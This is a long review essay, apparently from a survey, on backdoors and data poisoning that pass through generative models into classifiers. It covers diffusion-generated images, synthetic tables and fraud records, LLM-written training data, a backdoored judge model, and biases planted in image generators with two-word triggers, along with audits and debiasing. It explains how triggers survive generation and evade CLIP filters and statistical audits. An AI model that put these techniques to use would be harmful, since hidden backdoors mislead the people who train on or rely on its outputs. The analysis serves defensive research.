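*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on people who use a diffusion model to enlarge a set of training images. The attacker trains the model on images in which one class, such as airplanes, carries a faint pattern. The captions are correct and the loss is standard, so the model learns the pattern as part of what an airplane looks like. The attacker then publishes the model.

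A victim downloads the backdoored image generator and uses it to generate pictures by class name. Only the airplane pictures contain the trigger pattern. When the victim trains a classifier on these pictures, the pattern reliably predicts the label "airplane", so the classifier learns to use it alongside wings and tails. An attacker can later add the pattern to a picture of a dog to make the classifier classify it as an airplane.

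Lu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, training the diffusion model from scratch and mixing its output with an equal number of clean real images. If they had marked the whole class, marked images made up 5% of the classifier's training set. They compared the results with direct attacks that put the same share of marked real images into the training set:

| Trigger | Whole class marked: direct | Whole class marked: via generator | Half marked: direct | Half marked: via generator |
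|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (broad stripes) | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC (faint corner patches) | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus (fine pattern) | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT (fine pattern, different for each image) | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

The stripes worked slightly better through the generator, rising from 96.80% to 99.61%, while the fine patterns lost a good deal of their effect.

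When only half the class was marked, success with the stripes fell by 23 points through the generator but by only 5 in the direct attack. This drop is harder to explain, because a generator that copied the stripes at full strength onto half of its airplanes would give the classifier the same share of marked images as the direct attack. Lu and colleagues attribute it to the generator reproducing the pattern less consistently. Pan and colleagues had found the opposite with a small stamped pattern, which their model produced more often than it had appeared in training, so the effect probably depends on the pattern and the model.

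The victim has little reason to be suspicious. With the whole class marked, the classifiers were 94.2% to 94.4% accurate on clean images, compared with 93.8% for one trained without synthetic data. The generators' FID also hardly changed. But a careful user might question their Inception Score, an older measure that rewards varied images a classifier can confidently identify, which rose from 10.0 to 16.0 with the stripes.

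### Why fine triggers disappear

Stable Diffusion and similar systems compress a picture before they add or remove noise. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, but Stable Diffusion's compressed version has 4,096. The decoder fills in plausible texture when it expands the compressed version, so broad stripes can survive but slight changes to individual pixels blur or vanish.

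Denoising can erase a trigger even without compression. Because training minimises squared error, the network's best guess from a very noisy picture is an average of the clean pictures that could lie behind it. If the marked pictures are $x_i + \delta_i$, the average of $N$ of them is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i+\delta_i) = \bar{x} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i$$

The last term is still $\delta$ when every picture has the same pattern $\delta$, but it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ when the patterns vary independently around zero. COMBAT's patterns differ from picture to picture, so much of the trigger can cancel out in the early steps. In the later steps, a faint irregular pattern looks much like leftover noise, which the network has learned to remove. The CIFAR-10 model works directly on pixels, so compression can't explain the losses in the table.

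Lu and colleagues therefore trained COMBAT's pattern to keep working after blurring, and averaged the patterns over many images so that the whole class got the same one. On CIFAR-10, these changes raised the attack's success rate through the generator from 75.0% to 79.8%.

### Fine-tuning an existing generator

Few attackers would train a large diffusion model from scratch. Lu and colleagues estimate that this takes hundreds of GPU-hours, while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion takes about one hour. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ten ImageNet classes, with golf balls as the target.

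Simply fine-tuning the diffusion model on marked golf balls gave an attack success rate of 2.5%. The pattern also appeared in images of the other classes, and a classifier can't use a mark that appears in every class to predict the label. The full method uses the blurred, uniform trigger, adds clean pictures of the other classes to the training data, and penalises the model for treating marked and clean golf balls too similarly during denoising.

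| Method | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning | 2.5% | 79.2 |
| Full method without clean pictures of other classes | 0.2% | 73.5 |
| Full method without the improved trigger | 26.4% | 25.6 |
| Full method without the penalty | 38.7% | 24.9 |
| Full method | 46.5% | 24.8 |

Even 46.5% may be an overestimate, because Lu and colleagues tested the classifiers with a stronger trigger than the one they had taught the generator, raising the strength setting from 10 to 25 on a scale of 255. Stripes reached 63.7%, also with a stronger trigger at test time.

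The attack also worked on users with very little data, who need a generator most. In one test, the researchers trained the last layer of a classifier on synthetic images and reached an attack success rate of up to 64.5%. In another, the victim had five real images of each class and added 800 synthetic ones. This raised accuracy on clean images by more than ten percentage points, and the backdoor still worked.

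### Setting off the generator by chance

In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers using noise triggers can't control the noise on a victim's machine. Their generator instead sometimes adds a mark to outputs of one class when the noise is ordinary.

During training, the attacker adds a small pattern to the noise for a limited range of denoising steps. If the requested class is the one under attack, the model learns to produce an image with a magenta square. For other classes, it learns to produce a normal image even when the trigger is present. A 4-by-4-pixel trigger set off the backdoor in about 15% of ordinary samples of German traffic signs, compared with about 1% for an 8-by-8 trigger, presumably because random noise resembles a smaller pattern more often. The backdoor worked when the pattern appeared early or midway through denoising but mostly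 failed when it appeared in the last 500 of 1,000 steps.

The researchers tried three versions. In the "same-class" version, the marked picture shows the object the user asked for. In "one-to-one", it shows an object from one other class, and in "all-to-one", the object can come from any class, so the user unknowingly gives the picture the wrong label. The researchers trained classifiers on the generated pictures and then added the square to test images. Each table cell gives the share of pictures generated for the attacked class that were marked, followed by the attack success rate.

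| Dataset | Same-class | One-to-one | All-to-one | Success rate after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.8% / 96.5% | 28.5% / 90.6% | 15.0% / 95.0% | 11.6% |
| German traffic signs | 11.5% / 28.4% | 22.3% / 80.3% | 6.2% / 98.5% | 3.9% |
| Canadian and US signs | 11.7% / 64.4% | 2.7% / 100% | 18.4% / 86.9% | 2.5% |

Very few marked pictures can be enough to pass on a backdoor. For the Canadian and US signs, Aiken and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in each of 40 classes, so a marked share of 2.7% in one class is about 27 pictures out of 40,000. The mark was a bright magenta square, however, which is easy for a classifier to learn and easy for a person to notice. They chose it so that software could count the marks, and they expect subtler ones to be possible.

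They say the attacker controls the rate of marking, but the same trigger size and timing produced rates from 2.7% to 28.5%. The one-to-one version also missed its goal of making the classifier misclassify marked pictures of only one class, because the classifiers tended to misclassify marked pictures of any class. With the faster DDIM sampler, success ranged from 17.6% to 98.5%.

### Where the backdoor is

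The harm in both attacks is an ordinary classifier backdoor, which the generator causes by supplying poisoned training data. Attack success rate and clean accuracy are therefore the right measures, as they are for other classifier backdoors.

The generator in *Data-Chain Backdoor* has no backdoor under Rawat and colleagues' definition, because it needs no trigger and returns marked images in response to ordinary requests for an airplane, which violates the stealth condition for that class. TEMPO-Diffusion's generator has a trigger, but the attack on the classifier depends on ordinary noise activating it, which a stealthy backdoor is supposed to avoid.

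If a backdoored generator met the stealth condition perfectly, its ordinary outputs would follow the same distribution as a clean model's. So would any training set made from them, which means the backdoor could not pass to a model trained on that set. An attacker therefore has to choose between a backdoor that stays hidden in the generator and one that spreads. A backdoor that spreads has to leave a mark in the generated images that goes unnoticed.

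The share of the classifier's training set that carries the mark is

$$q = s \cdot \pi \cdot r$$

where $s$ is the synthetic share of the data, $\pi$ is the attacked class's share of the synthetic data and $r$ is how often the generator marks that class. In the first CIFAR-10 experiment, $q = 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 5\%$. If the generator adds the mark only when it receives a secret trigger, $r$ is close to zero.

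### Text written by language models

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) planted five standard backdoors in a language model with 8 billion parameters and had it answer ordinary questions to create training data. Most of the backdoors worked well when triggered, but no more than 0.45% of the generated answers contained the attacker's content. People who create such data rarely ask about the attacker's topic or use the trigger, and poisoning the model more heavily wouldn't change that. In the public question sets that the researchers examined, at most 0.24% of questions were relevant to a given attack.

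The researchers then inserted the attacker's text into ordinary training answers, after common phrases that can continue in many ways. Combined with the standard attacks, this raised the share of generated answers containing the attacker's text to between 25% and 79%. It also made the attack far more conspicuous, since anyone who reads a few dozen answers will probably see the text. Software that detects sudden changes in word predictability found 87% of randomly placed insertions in the poisoned training data, but only 29% when the researchers chose the position and blended in the wording.

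The risk also depends on whether the victim receives only the generator's text or its token probabilities as well. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the output of teacher models that refuse any request containing a trigger. The training data contained no examples of the backdoor. Students trained only on the teachers' written answers refused 1.1% of triggered requests on average, compared with 0.75% before training. When students were also trained on the teachers' probabilities for every possible next token, the average was 57.5% and the highest rate was 85.5%. Probabilities can reveal a slight tendency to refuse that rarely shows up in the text, so a victim who receives only text is much safer from this kind of backdoor.

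A trigger can also enter synthetic training data when a clean model rewrites poisoned text. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) had three language models turn poisoned exam questions into new training data. As with images, broad features survived better than fine details. Rare words used as triggers disappeared completely, and invisible characters almost completely. An unusual format for the answer options survived every time, and a trigger based on the question's topic survived in more than 99% of cases.

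### Triggers in tables

To place triggers in columns that accept only certain values, *CatBack* turns categories into numbers. In a column where the most common category occurs $c_{\max}$ times, a category that occurs $c$ times becomes

$$r = \frac{c_{\max}-c}{c_{\max}-1}$$

Suppose that a column of payment methods contains 900 cards, 90 transfers and 10 cheques. Cards become 0, transfers 0.901 and cheques 0.990. Subtracting 0.09 from a cheque gives 0.900, which the method rounds to the nearest valid value, a transfer. (Categories with the same count get slightly different numbers.)

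The attacker can now use one list of shifts, $\delta$, to change every column of a record, including columns that hold categories as well as those that hold amounts. To find $\delta$, the attacker trains a model on clean data and searches for shifts that push records towards the target label while keeping the values close to common ones. The attacker then applies the shifts to a small share of the training records, gives them the target label and converts the numbers back into categories. Because the shifts are added to each record's original values, the final values differ from record to record.

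With 1% of records poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests on five datasets. It also worked on XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, even though the attacker had computed the shifts on a different model. On census records, which mix numbers and categories, the attack succeeded 93% to 99.6% of the time with 2% of the records poisoned. A simpler trigger made of random valid values succeeded between 53% and nearly 100% of the time.

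One of the datasets contains 284,807 credit card transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. *CatBack* reports success rates above 99.8% at making the model label transactions "legitimate", but this is weak evidence that frauds got through. A rate such as 99.98% can't come from only a few hundred frauds, so the test apparently included legitimate transactions, which a clean model would label "legitimate" anyway. The reverse attack gives stronger evidence, since the trigger made all four models label transactions "fraud" at least 99.7% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned. This dataset doesn't test the method for categorical columns, because all its columns are numeric and the simpler trigger did just as well.

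### Synthetic fraud records

Because real frauds are rare, developers often generate synthetic ones to train a classifier. Synthetic records then make up a very large share of the fraud class, but an attacker can't easily use them to get frauds past the classifier. If the attacker puts a mark on the synthetic frauds, the classifier learns to treat marked records as fraudulent, while a fraudster wants them treated as legitimate. An attacker could still use such a mark to get someone else's payments blocked.

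An attacker might do better by making the generator leave something out. Suppose a company has 250,000 legitimate payments and 500 frauds, and 1% of each are of a certain type. The company generates another 249,500 frauds to balance the classes. If the generator works properly, about half of the payments of that type in the training set are frauds, the same as for other types. If the generator has been tampered with so that it never produces that type, only 5 of the 2,505 payments of that type are frauds, and the classifier will probably learn to let them all through. The payment type then works as a trigger, although other people's frauds of that type would get through too. The company could discover the omission by comparing how often each value occurs in its real and synthetic frauds, but an omitted combination of common values would be harder to find.

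The attacker has more freedom when the whole table is synthetic, as when a bank shares artificial records to protect its customers' privacy. A malicious supplier can then mark the legitimate records or attach wrong labels, because generators for tables can produce the label column along with the others. A fraud labelled "legitimate" in a row of 30 numbers is much harder to notice than a picture of a dog labelled "airplane". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, point out that the recipient can't easily audit such a table without access to the real records.

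In the closest test of this route, researchers flipped labels in three real datasets, trained three kinds of tabular generator on the results, and then trained classifiers on the synthetic records. The accuracy of one type of classifier, a small neural network, fell by 44% when half of the labels were flipped and by about 3% when a tenth were. The damage passed through the generators, but the attack had no trigger and only made the classifiers less accurate.

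Other work supports the separate steps. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) found that classifiers trained on synthetic credit default records performed almost as well as those trained on real ones, so the generators preserve patterns that predict the label. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) reported success rates close to 100% for triggers placed directly in tables. The survey of these attacks in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes one that leaves the labels correct, as *Data-Chain Backdoor* does with images.

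No published study appears to have passed a trigger through a tabular generator and into a fraud classifier, so the link between these steps is an inference. A generator might reproduce each column well but lose the combination of values that makes up the trigger, much as diffusion models lose fine patterns. A common category or a simple pair of values would probably survive better than a small shift spread over 30 columns.

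## Unfair outputs on demand

Salem and colleagues also warned that a backdoored GAN could generate unfair data when triggered. They gave this as a reason to study the attack but did not define or measure unfairness. Other researchers have since planted gender, race and age biases in image generators, and one group used a skewed generator to make someone else's classifier unfair.

### Two meanings of "unfair"

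A generator is unfair when some group appears too often or too rarely in its outputs. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, a paper on finding and removing planted biases, define bias as

$$\text{Bias}(c,a) = P(a \mid c) - P_{\text{desired}}(a \mid c)$$

where $c$ is something in the prompt, such as a doctor, and $a$ is a feature that the prompt leaves open, such as being a woman. Someone has to choose the desired share. It could be one half or the share of women among real doctors, and a model can be fair by one standard and unfair by the other.

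A classifier is unfair when its decisions or its errors differ between groups. Let $\hat Y = 1$ be a favourable decision such as a loan, $Y$ the correct decision and $S$ the group, 0 or 1. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, use two common measures:

$$\text{parity difference} = \big|P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=0)\big|$$

$$\text{odds difference} = \max_{y\in\{0,1\}} \big|P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, S=1) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, S=0)\big|$$

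Parity difference compares approval rates between two groups. Odds difference compares them separately for people who should get the loan and people who shouldn't, and takes the larger gap. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) instead divides one group's approval rate by the other's. It cites the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the other group's.

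The measures can give conflicting results. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan, and a lender approves exactly those people. The odds difference is zero, but the parity difference is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule.

A generator of labelled records can be unfair in its group shares, its labels or both. A synthetic table could be 90% men and still show the same approval rate for men and women. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *FairGAN*, also distinguish the fairness of a labelled dataset from that of a classifier trained on it. In their example, someone replaces a table's gender column with random values. Approval no longer depends on the recorded gender, but the other columns still reveal people's real gender, so a classifier can learn to discriminate using them.

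### What one image can show

Suppose a clean model draws a woman for half of all prompts about doctors and a backdoored model does so for 80% of triggered prompts. A picture of a woman is then only 1.6 times as likely to come from the backdoored model. An auditor who started with even odds would now put the probability of a backdoor at 62%. Ten pictures with eight women and two men, a typical result from the backdoored model, would raise the odds to about seven to one:

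$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right)^{2} \approx 6.9$$

By contrast, a face generator that draws a stop sign gives itself away with one picture.

Salem and colleagues trained a CelebA generator to produce only female faces when triggered, which was the closest they came to a test of fairness. They scored its images with FID, which doesn't measure how many of the faces are female, and they didn't train a classifier on the images to see whether it treated men and women differently.

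It is also unclear who would need this backdoor. Its trigger is in the noise, which the operator controls, and an operator with a clean generator can get 80% women by discarding three out of every four images of men. The backdoor would be useful mainly if someone else checked how the operator selected images but not where the noise came from.

### Two ordinary words as a trigger

In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) use a pair of common words in the prompt as the trigger, such as "president" and "writing", which ordinary users set off without knowing. When both words appear, the model tends to draw a bald president in a red tie. The picture still shows a president writing, so the user has no obvious reason to complain.

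The attacker first asks GPT-4, a language model, for short prompts that contain both the trigger words and the planted feature. GPT-4 then expands them into detailed prompts, which the attacker gives to Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to make the pictures. Before training, the attacker deletes the planted feature from each caption. For example, a picture of a bald president in a red tie gets a caption about a president writing, which is true but incomplete. The model learns to add the missing feature when a prompt contains the trigger words.

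This also helps the poisoned data get past filters. Some dataset builders use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to discard pictures that don't match their captions. About 78% of the generated pairs passed the threshold used for LAION-400M, a large public dataset. An attacker couldn't simply collect such pictures from the web, because LAION-400M had 1,005 captions with both "president" and "writing" but only one picture with the bald head and red tie.

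Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on 400 poisoned pictures and 800 clean ones. Each clean caption contained only one of the two trigger words, so that the backdoor would activate only when a prompt contained both. They put the cost at $12.80 to $17.80, which covers the poisoned pictures and the prompts but not the clean pictures or the computing time for fine-tuning.

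They had each model generate 20 images for each of 300 varied prompts, then used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to check each image for the planted feature. The table gives the share of images with that feature, first for the backdoored model and then for a clean one.

| Trigger words | Planted feature | Both words | First word only | Second word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
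| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 64.6% / 12.0% | 18.6% / 8.5% | 1.0% / 0.3% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 68.8% / 43.9% | 42.6% / 32.1% | 29.8% / 23.1% |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | 68.5% / 8.6% | 59.7% / 14.7% | 37.9% / 15.8% |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 80.8% / 18.2% | 33.9% / 16.6% | 31.1% / 9.8% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 50.2% / 13.5% | 20.4% / 19.4% | 22.9% / 20.4% |
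| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 47.4% / 6.9% | 13.4% / 7.8% | 6.4% / 5.4% |

The attack raised every rate, but the stated range of four to eight times doesn't hold for age. The clean model already drew an old person in 43.9% of images of Chinese people eating, so the backdoor multiplied that rate by only 1.6. The average match between prompt and picture hardly changed. The vision-language model classifies skin colour reasonably well, matching people's labels on 97.6% of 500 images, but Naseh and colleagues report no similar check for gender or age.

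The two-word trigger was much less precise for some features than for others. "Professor" alone raised the share of women by 45 percentage points, three quarters of the effect of both words together. "President" alone produced about a fifth of the full effect for the bald head and red tie, and almost none for the yellow wall. Naseh and colleagues found that additional clean pictures reduced the effects of single trigger words.

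The professor result also shows why the desired share matters. If the desired share is one half, the clean model was 41 points away and the backdoored model only 18, so by that standard the attack made the model fairer. Naseh and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could correct biases. Whether or not the result is fairer, the backdoor is a security problem because it overrides what the model's owner intended.

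They also varied the size of the fine-tuning set from 10,000 to 200,000 pictures while keeping the same 400 poisoned ones. Even with the largest set, where poisoned pictures made up 0.2%, the planted feature appeared far more often in the model's outputs than in a clean model's. Further fine-tuning on as many as 50,000 clean pictures weakened the bias but did not remove it.

Language models can carry similar biases. A model that writes job references could describe women less warmly whenever the request mentions a certain employer, and each letter would look normal by itself. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare letters for many pairs of candidates who differ only in gender. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes attacks that control the sentiment of whole passages, and Naseh and colleagues cite studies in which biased writing assistants shifted their users' own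 views. When a language model grades answers or applications, the measures used for classifiers apply instead. Tong and colleagues backdoored a judge model so that it gave top grades to answers containing a meaningless word. An attacker could instead choose a word that one group uses more than another, which would make the grades unfair.

### Skewed data without a trigger

An attacker can also make a generator unfair all the time. In *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied an organisation that trains a diffusion model on private data and lets another organisation train a classifier on samples from it. The diffusion model's owner never sees the classifier and can influence it only by choosing its own model's training data.

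For example, the owner might have 1,000 photographs each of smiling men, unsmiling men, smiling women and unsmiling women. The owner selects 800 smiling men, 200 unsmiling men, 200 smiling women and 800 unsmiling women. Half of the selected people are still men and half are smiling, and every label is correct. But a classifier trained on this set can learn to treat a male face as evidence of a smile.

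Luo and colleagues automated the selection using mutual information, $I$, which is zero when two variables are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. From the full data, with features $X$, group $S$ and label $Y$, they choose a subset, marked $p$, that solves

$$\max\ I(S_p;Y_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|I(X,S;Y) - I(X_p,S_p;Y_p)\big| \le \xi$$

The first part ties the label to the group. The constraint keeps the data about as useful for predicting the label as before, so the recipient's classifier stays accurate. The method picks some records at random, then adds the rest one at a time, each time looking for the group and label that most increase $I(S_p;Y_p)$.

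In the main comparison, the attacker chose half of the training data this way. One task was to predict whether a face in CelebA was smiling, and the other was to predict whether annotators had called it attractive. The table gives the ranges over both tasks and all models of each type.

| Generator and attack | Relative loss of accuracy | Increase in parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models, selected data | 1.7% to 3.7% | 0.27 to 0.33 |
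| GANs and a variational autoencoder, selected data | 4.3% to 7.6% | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Diffusion models, flipped labels | 17.8% to 29.2% | 0.36 to 0.45 |

Diffusion models make the attack more effective because they reproduce the proportions of their training data more closely. Flipping labels makes the classifier even less fair, but it also lowers accuracy, which would probably alert the recipient. When the recipient mixed in an equal number of real pictures, the increase in parity difference fell to about 0.10.

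The small loss of accuracy has a less obvious explanation. In the test data, half of each group was smiling. If the classifier says that a share $a$ of the men and a smaller share $b$ of the women are smiling, it must be wrong about at least $|a-\frac12|$ of the men and $|b-\frac12|$ of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, its error rate is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\left|a-\tfrac12\right| + \left|b-\tfrac12\right|\right) \ge \frac{a-b}{2}$$

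A parity difference of 0.33 implies an error rate of at least 16.6%. Since the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 3.7%, the clean classifier must already have been wrong at least 13% of the time. Much of the attack's effect came from changing which people the classifier got wrong. This would be much harder to do unnoticed with a nearly perfect classifier, at least on balanced test data.

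This is data poisoning but not a backdoor, because the skew is in every sample and nobody has to activate it. Gender has the same role here as the pattern on the airplanes in *Data-Chain Backdoor*. But the attacker doesn't add anything to the classifier's input, and the recipient can find the problem by comparing the classifier's results for men and women.

An attacker could turn the skew into a backdoor by making it depend on words in the recipient's prompts. Naseh and colleagues showed that a pair of words can change a group's share, and Luo and colleagues showed that a skew in synthetic data can carry over to a classifier trained on that data. But Naseh and colleagues didn't train classifiers on their images, so the combined attack is an inference from the two results.

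### Poisoning the classifier directly

Someone who can add records to a classifier's training data can make the classifier unfair without using a generator. Solans and colleagues place a poisoned record in the training set, work out how a small change to that record would alter the trained classifier, and adjust the record to make the classifier less fair on separate validation data. They tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Florida that records whether police rearrested them within two years.

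When the attackers had full knowledge of the classifier, unfairness increased steadily as they added poisoned records. When they designed the records against a substitute model, the results became erratic above about 20% poison and accuracy sometimes fell sharply. Records designed against logistic regression had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

Chan and Tong use a simpler method that doesn't require gradients. They look for people whose predicted outcome doesn't match their group, such as a member of the advantaged group whom a substitute model would reject. They then add copies of those records with the label changed to match the group. With enough copies, the classifier can learn to decide by group alone, which gives the highest possible value on both fairness measures.

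When they added one poisoned record for every clean one, the odds difference reached its maximum of 1 in four of twelve combinations of dataset and classifier. Accuracy fell by 4 to 42 percentage points, and by at least 18 points in all but one combination. An owner who checks accuracy would notice most of these attacks, so the results are better evidence of how unfair a classifier can become than of what an attacker could hide. Luo and colleagues' attack caused smaller differences but was much harder to notice, and the attacker had no access to the classifier's training data.

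### Auditing group shares

The second half of Luo and colleagues' study reverses the roles. The recipient wants to learn something private about the owner's data, such as the share of young customers. The recipient generates samples, uses another model to judge which ones show a young person, and counts. Such an attack reveals a property of the whole dataset, whereas membership inference concerns a single record. For $m$ samples and a judge with error rate $\epsilon_d$, Luo and colleagues show that the estimated share $\hat r$ is close to the generator's true share $r$:

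$$P\big(|\hat r - r| \ge \epsilon + \epsilon_d\big) \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

With 150 samples and a judge that is right 90% of the time, the estimate has less than a 10% chance of being off by 0.2 or more. In practice, 200 samples from a diffusion model usually gave an error below 0.1. The estimates were worse for GANs, including one that drew the digit 0 in 80% of its samples when the correct share was 50%.

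Luo and colleagues suggest that recipients use the same method to audit a generator for bias. A recipient would have to count within each label to catch Luo and colleagues' own attack. In the smiling example, the overall share of men is a normal 50%, but men make up 80% of the people who smile. An unusual share doesn't prove bad intent, because the owner might have changed the proportions to hide the original ones from recipients. When Luo and colleagues tested this as a privacy defence, the recipient's guesses became about as inaccurate as random ones.

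A trigger makes the audit much harder. Suppose it raises a group's share from 50% to 80%. For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error from $n$ samples is about $0.98/\sqrt n$. To make this margin as small as the shift, an auditor who knows the trigger needs

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 11$$

triggered samples. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger might sample prompts as users write them. If 1% of prompts contain the trigger, the overall share rises by only 0.3 points, from 50% to 50.3%, and the audit needs

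$$n = \left(\frac{0.98}{0.01 \times 0.3}\right)^2 \approx 107{,}000$$

samples. The number grows with the square of the trigger's rarity, so a trigger that is 100 times rarer requires 10,000 times as many samples. Both figures are also optimistic, because an audit with a margin equal to the shift would miss the bias about half the time. To catch it 90% of the time, the auditor needs about 25 triggered samples or 292,000 ordinary ones.

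Even 292,000 samples would help only if the auditor knew the clean model's share to within a fraction of a percentage point and could label the images almost perfectly. The vision-language model that Naseh and colleagues used found dark skin in 87.4% of the images, while people found it in 89.0% of the same images. That 1.6-point error is five times as large as the shift the auditor is looking for, and more samples don't reduce it.

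If the judge's errors are known, the auditor can correct for them. Suppose the judge recognises a share $t$ of the people in the group and wrongly includes a share $f$ of the others. Then

$$r = \frac{\hat r - f}{t - f}$$

One of Luo and colleagues' judges correctly identified 80% of people aged 18 to 20 ($t = 0.8$) and misclassified 10% of people in their thirties as 18 to 20 ($f = 0.1$). When the true share of people aged 18 to 20 was 90%, the judge put 73% in that group, and the formula recovers the true share: $(0.73-0.1)/(0.8-0.1) = 0.9$. But to detect a shift of 0.3 points, the auditor would also need to know $t$ and $f$ very precisely.

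Searching for the trigger also takes a lot of computation. Pairing 1,000 nouns with 1,000 verbs or adjectives gives a million combinations, which would require 25 million images at 25 each, and tens of thousands of harmless pairs would look suspicious by chance. Because of leakage, the auditor could instead test the 1,000 nouns alone with 25,000 images, and "professor" would stand out clearly. This would not find the yellow wall, which barely leaked, or any feature the auditor hadn't thought to look for.

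### Removing a planted bias

AutoDebias is meant to find such features without a list of biases to look for. The user generates a few images from each prompt that might contain a trigger. A vision-language model looks for features that appear unusually often and suggests alternatives, such as a surgical cap for a doctor who always wears a bandana. The method then fine-tunes the generator, using a version of CLIP to reward the alternatives and penalise the suspicious features. Two of every three training steps use ordinary pictures and captions to preserve image quality.

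Cai and colleagues tested AutoDebias on 17 backdoors they had planted in Stable Diffusion using Naseh and colleagues' method. Given ten images, it detected the planted feature with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for an earlier tool, OpenBias. But OpenBias's average covers only two of the five categories, and people had chosen test images that clearly showed the planted feature. The prompts also came from models known to have a backdoor, so the test provides little evidence about how well AutoDebias can find the trigger.

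Three vision-language models judged the repaired generators. The table gives the share of images that still had the planted feature.

| Judge | All backdoors, before | All backdoors, after | Gender, after | Race, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 88.4% | 11.8% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.4% | 15.7% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 90.1% | 20.4% | 7.8% | 43.3% |

Cai and colleagues call the remaining rates negligible, but 12% to 20% is too high for that. The judges' results also differ widely. For another repair method, two judges detected the planted racial feature in at least 95% of images and the third in 1.7%, so any single judge's results for race are weak evidence.

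AutoDebias treats a lower rate of the planted attribute as better, which makes sense for a bandana but not for gender. If the planted gender falls from about 88% of images to 9%, the other gender appears in roughly 91%, so the repair has replaced the attacker's bias with an equally large one in the opposite direction. A fair repair would aim for the desired share instead of zero.

AutoDebias also ignores weaker biases, because it acts only if a feature's share exceeds the expected share by more than 60 percentage points. Even a model that draws only women would not trigger it if the expected share of women is 50%. If the clean models' rates are used as the expected shares, only one of Naseh and colleagues' six backdoors, the dark-skinned doctor, would exceed the threshold. The threshold reduces false alarms when there are only a few images, but an attacker can easily stay hidden by keeping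 the bias below it.

### Planted and ordinary bias

Models without a backdoor can be just as skewed. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, gave clean generators prompts that didn't mention gender, such as "a person wearing a watch". Another model captioned the images, and the researchers counted the words in the captions:

| Generator | "Man" | "Woman" | Share of "man" among the two |
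|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 1,326 | 940 | 59% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 1,392 | 776 | 64% |
| Kandinsky | 2,033 | 536 | 79% |

Kandinsky's share is almost the same as the 80% in the audit example, but it applies to ordinary prompts rather than only 1% of prompts. This kind of bias probably matters more to most users than a rare trigger. It can also hide a planted bias in the same direction, since an auditor who expects mostly men won't be surprised to see a few more men.

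An attacker can plant a bias on a subject where the model was previously fair, and the model can still behave well in any audit that doesn't use the trigger. An overall bias like Kandinsky's, by contrast, shows up in a few dozen images.

For a fine-tuned model, the auditor can run the same prompts through the original version and compare the shares. This separates biases that the fine-tuning added from those the model already had. The comparison requires about twice as many images from each model, because both shares are estimates. It doesn't help if the original also had a backdoor.

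The comparison can't establish intent, because careless fine-tuning on unbalanced pictures can also add a bias. The pattern across prompts is better evidence of intent. In the backdoored model, the bald head and red tie appeared in 18.6% of images for "president" alone, 1.0% for "writing" alone and 64.6% for both. Unbalanced data would more often affect every prompt about presidents, so a jump that depends on an arbitrary pair of words is reason to suspect that someone planted the bias.

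## Membership inference and backdoors

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a generator on scans of patients with an eye disease, the result could reveal someone's diagnosis. A regulator could use the same method to show that a company trained on data it had no right to use.

### A guessing game

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri et al., 2022) describes membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger draws a dataset $D$ and tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model on $D$ alone or on $D$ plus a record $x$. The attacker knows $x$, can query the trained model, and has to guess whether $x$ was added.

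Random guessing wins half the time. A serious leak is still possible when an attack's win rate is only slightly higher, because the attack may identify a few people with near certainty and do no better than guessing on the rest. Researchers therefore often set a low false alarm rate, the share of non-members wrongly called members, and report the detection rate, the share of members correctly identified, at that setting.

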